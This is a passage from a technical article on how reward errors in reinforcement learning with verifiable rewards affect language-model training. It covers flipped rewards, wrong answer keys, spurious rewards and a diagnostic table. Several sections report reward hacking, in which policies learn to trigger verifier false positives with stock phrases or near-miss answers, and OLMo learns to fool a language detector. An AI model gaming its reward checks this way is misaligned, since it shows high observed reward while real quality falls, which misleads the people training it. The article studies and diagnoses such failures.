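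*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped all the rewards for a random share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. At 50 per cent it didn't learn. Both results fit the equation, since $J$ is 0.2 in the first case and zero in the second.

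Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 per cent of questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. The equation describes the average update and leaves out the variation around it. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that a run of bad updates can take a weaker policy to a point where it rarely gives a right answer, and the factor $p^2$ then makes recovery very slow.

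The effect of reward errors depends on how they are grouped as well as how many there are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 programming problems, with sixteen answers per problem. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they flipped the results for all sixteen answers to a problem together, and chose again which groups to flip each time a problem came up.

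With correct rewards, the score averaged 0.890 over two fixed late evaluations. It fell by less than one point with up to 20 per cent of groups flipped and by 2.0 points with 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so the data don't establish a safe level of noise. The best scores fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.817 with 40 per cent of groups flipped and 0.599 with 50 per cent.

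Flipping the results of individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. The best score was 0.864 with 10 per cent of answers flipped and 0.891 with 10 per cent of groups flipped, although $J$ is 0.8 in both cases. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs, but Plesner and colleagues show why grouping could matter. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every normalised reward in it, so the average update is exactly $1-2\times0.1 = 0.8$ times the correct one. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards are still identical after the flip and the group causes no update.

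With individual flips, a group of sixteen right answers contains at least one marked wrong 81 per cent of the time. GRPO then pushes the policy away from that answer with a large normalised reward. These pushes average to zero, but they add variance to the update.

The result at 50 per cent shows that learning the format can raise a model's score even if it doesn't learn to write better programs. With half the groups flipped, the test results don't indicate which programs are better, yet the best score still rose from the untrained model's 0.487 to 0.599. Plesner and colleagues had not corrupted the reward's 0.25 penalty for answers without a proper code block, so the policy could still learn the format.

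### When noise lowers the endpoint

A delayed run looks like one with a lower endpoint if training stops too soon. The learning-rate schedule can make the two harder to tell apart. Egashira and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve over 500 steps, a common choice that brings it close to zero at the end. A slow run then flattens out whether or not the policy could still improve. To distinguish the two cases, the designer has to continue training with a learning rate that hasn't decayed.

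A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. It pulls the policy back towards its starting success rate $p_0$ while the reward pulls it up, and in Rad and colleagues' model the two balance when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}}\;p(1-p)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.2 and $\eta/\beta$ is 10. With a perfect verifier, training settles at a success rate of 0.87. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.25, it settles at 0.69. More steps won't close this gap, but a weaker penalty would narrow it.

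### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, such as the earlier example of a verifier that tends to accept a persuasive phrase, but random errors have no pattern to exploit. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added one type of error at a time to the correct verifier and trained two models. The table gives the percentage of new problems the models solved in one attempt.

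| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 | – |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay; lower endpoint for OLMo |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
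| Accepts any answer with a phrase typical of good work | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a phrase typical of poor work | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

All three harmful errors make the verifier accept wrong answers in a way the policy can learn to exploit. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate climbed to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then passed, so most groups had identical rewards and the policy had almost nothing left to learn from. By that point, the observed reward was high and steady, which a designer without a trusted score could mistake for success.

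To predict whether a phrase leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage. They took the untrained model's answers that contain the phrase and averaged their normalised rewards under a perfect verifier. A positive value means answers with the phrase are better than average. They then trained about 60 more OLMo models, each with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase.

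Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative advantage mostly did no harm, because the policy stopped using them. For example, a phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.13 appeared in 12.8 per cent of the untrained model's answers, and the trusted score ended at 0.02. Another phrase had a similar advantage, −0.14, but appeared in 5.9 per cent of answers, and the score ended at 0.89.

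The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct answer or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed their estimates in one direction.

Consistent false negatives did much less damage, because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector. The trusted curves for both models show a long delay.

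Switching temporarily to correct rewards can show whether reward errors are causing a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. A designer can test a stalled run by continuing from its latest checkpoint with trusted rewards for a while. If the trusted score starts to rise, reward errors were probably causing the plateau.

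A falling score can recover. When the most harmful phrase triggered a false pass only 80 per cent of the time, Qwen's score fell, recovered after about 100 steps and ended below the normal level. At 50 per cent, neither model exploited the error. The main patterns held across three seeds and in a shorter test with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all these tests used arithmetic, with errors the researchers had designed, and real verifiers may combine several kinds of error.

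### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which the wrong answer keys were the model's own mistakes.

In an existing set of supposedly wrong keys for mathematics problems, 16.4 per cent were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to match two equal expressions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the 12,769 problems that remained after these were removed.

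The model trained on the flawed key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. But its average observed reward during training was 149 per cent higher than that of the model trained on correct keys, because it already tended to make the mistakes in the key and so reproduced them more easily than right answers.

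Two other curves showed warning signs: the model's responses became shorter, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The gain in single-attempt accuracy had come with a loss of variety. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was also 9 per cent lower than with correct keys, but Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy to judge whether a run is going well.

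The average loss across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 questions that ask for a database query, corrected the 372 faulty keys, and trained five larger models on the original and corrected versions. Training on the corrected keys raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

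### Why "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

The last two papers describe different errors, which is why their titles seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the mistakes partly cancelled, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi resolve most such conflicts by separating random errors from errors that persist or that the policy can exploit.

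At low error rates, the two papers' results are also closer than you would expect from their titles. Zhu and Kang's models lost 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong. Plesner and colleagues' best score fell by 0.6 points when 10 per cent of groups were flipped, and the confidence interval for the change ran from −2.6 to +1.4.

When half the questions are affected, wrong keys seem to do less harm than random flips. With half the keys wrong, the best algorithm Zhu and Kang tried ended about 3 points below clean training on MATH-500, whereas Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half the questions. The signal factor helps to explain this. A flipped question has $J = -1$, which cancels a clean question with $J = 1$. A wrong key also makes $J$ negative, but usually less so, because only one wrong answer passes. If the model gives that answer in 20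 per cent of its wrong attempts, $J$ is −0.2, and the average over both halves is still 0.4. The two experiments used different models and algorithms, so this comparison is only rough.

The remaining differences come largely from the training setup. Rad et al. and Plesner et al. trained without a KL penalty. El Mansouri et al. used one, trained for a fixed number of epochs and left out the usual clipping of probability ratios. In their experiments, random reward errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the clipping in a short follow-up test raised the noisy model's score by about 6 points, so the errors didn't cause the whole drop.

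### When random rewards seem to work

A rising trusted curve doesn't prove that the reward is informative. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. For such rewards $J = 0$, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a recent mathematics competition.

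Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to ratio clipping, which limits some updates more than others. Random updates then no longer cancel exactly, and the policy's common behaviours become more common. In this model, those behaviours include reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to suit mathematics problems.

Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong enough models from other families improve too.

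The model before reinforcement learning is too weak a baseline for judging a reward, because random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones in the MATH-500 test. A designer should also compare against models trained with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and test on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

Sampling settings can mislead in a similar way. In Egashira and colleagues' study, Qwen3-1.7B before training solved 20.6 per cent of problems at a sampling temperature of 1 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6, because a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely. Lowering the temperature alone therefore produced about half of the model's apparent gain from training.

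### From pattern to cause

Ordinary training problems can look like reward noise. With correct rewards, Plesner and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.658 early in training to 0.505 at the end. Their Qwen3-8B ended 5.7 points lower when they excluded the least likely tokens, up to 5 per cent of the total probability, during sampling, compared with 2.0 points lower with 30 per cent of groups flipped. The best way to avoid blaming the verifier for such effects is to run a control with trusted rewards and otherwise identical settings, even if it covers only part of the data.

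When the trusted score falls, the direction of the observed reward also helps identify the cause. Training pushes the observed reward up, so if the policy is exploiting an error in it, the observed reward rises while the trusted score falls. When Plesner and colleagues used a small language model as the judge, its reward kept rising after the trusted score had peaked at 0.704. If both curves fall, training is failing to improve even the observed reward, and the training settings are the first thing to check.

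A flat trusted curve may mean that the rewards are uninformative or that they barely differ between responses to the same prompt. An unsuitable transformation can shrink these differences, as $x^6$ does for an untrained digit reader. The table covers both pass-or-fail rewards and scores.

| Trusted score | Observed reward | Likely cause in the reward | Rival cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rises by less than the trusted score | Random errors with $J$ above 0 | Learning rate too low | Score a sample both ways to estimate $J$. If it is near 1, raise the learning rate. |
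| Lower endpoint | Levels off early | Random errors with a short budget or a KL penalty | Learning rate has decayed; model has reached its limit | Continue at a constant learning rate, then weaken the penalty. Compare with a control run. |
| Lower endpoint | Higher than with correct rewards | Wrong keys that match the model's mistakes | Training problems easier than test problems | Recheck the keys of questions the model passes most often. |
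| Plateau | Near its maximum | False positives the policy has learned to trigger | Training problems now too easy | Rescore accepted answers. Continue with trusted rewards and see whether the score rises. |
| Collapse | Rises | Exploited errors, or $J$ below 0 | Trusted score comes from different problems | Score the same answers both ways and compare error rates early and late in training. |
| Collapse | Falls | Random errors that destabilise a weak policy | Learning rate too high; answers cut off at the length limit | Repeat with trusted rewards, then with a lower learning rate. Plot answer length. |
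| No learning | Flat, with varied rewards within prompts | $J$ near 0, or scores unrelated to quality | Learning rate too low | Compare rewards with trusted scores for the same answers. |
| No learning | Flat, with nearly equal rewards within prompts | Transformation too flat, or verifier rejects almost everything | Problems too hard for the model | Rescore rejected answers. Plot the spread of rewards before and after the transformation. |
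| Rises as expected | Rises | None | Format learning, existing habits or a benchmark the model has seen | Train with random and format-only rewards. Test on newer problems and another model family. |
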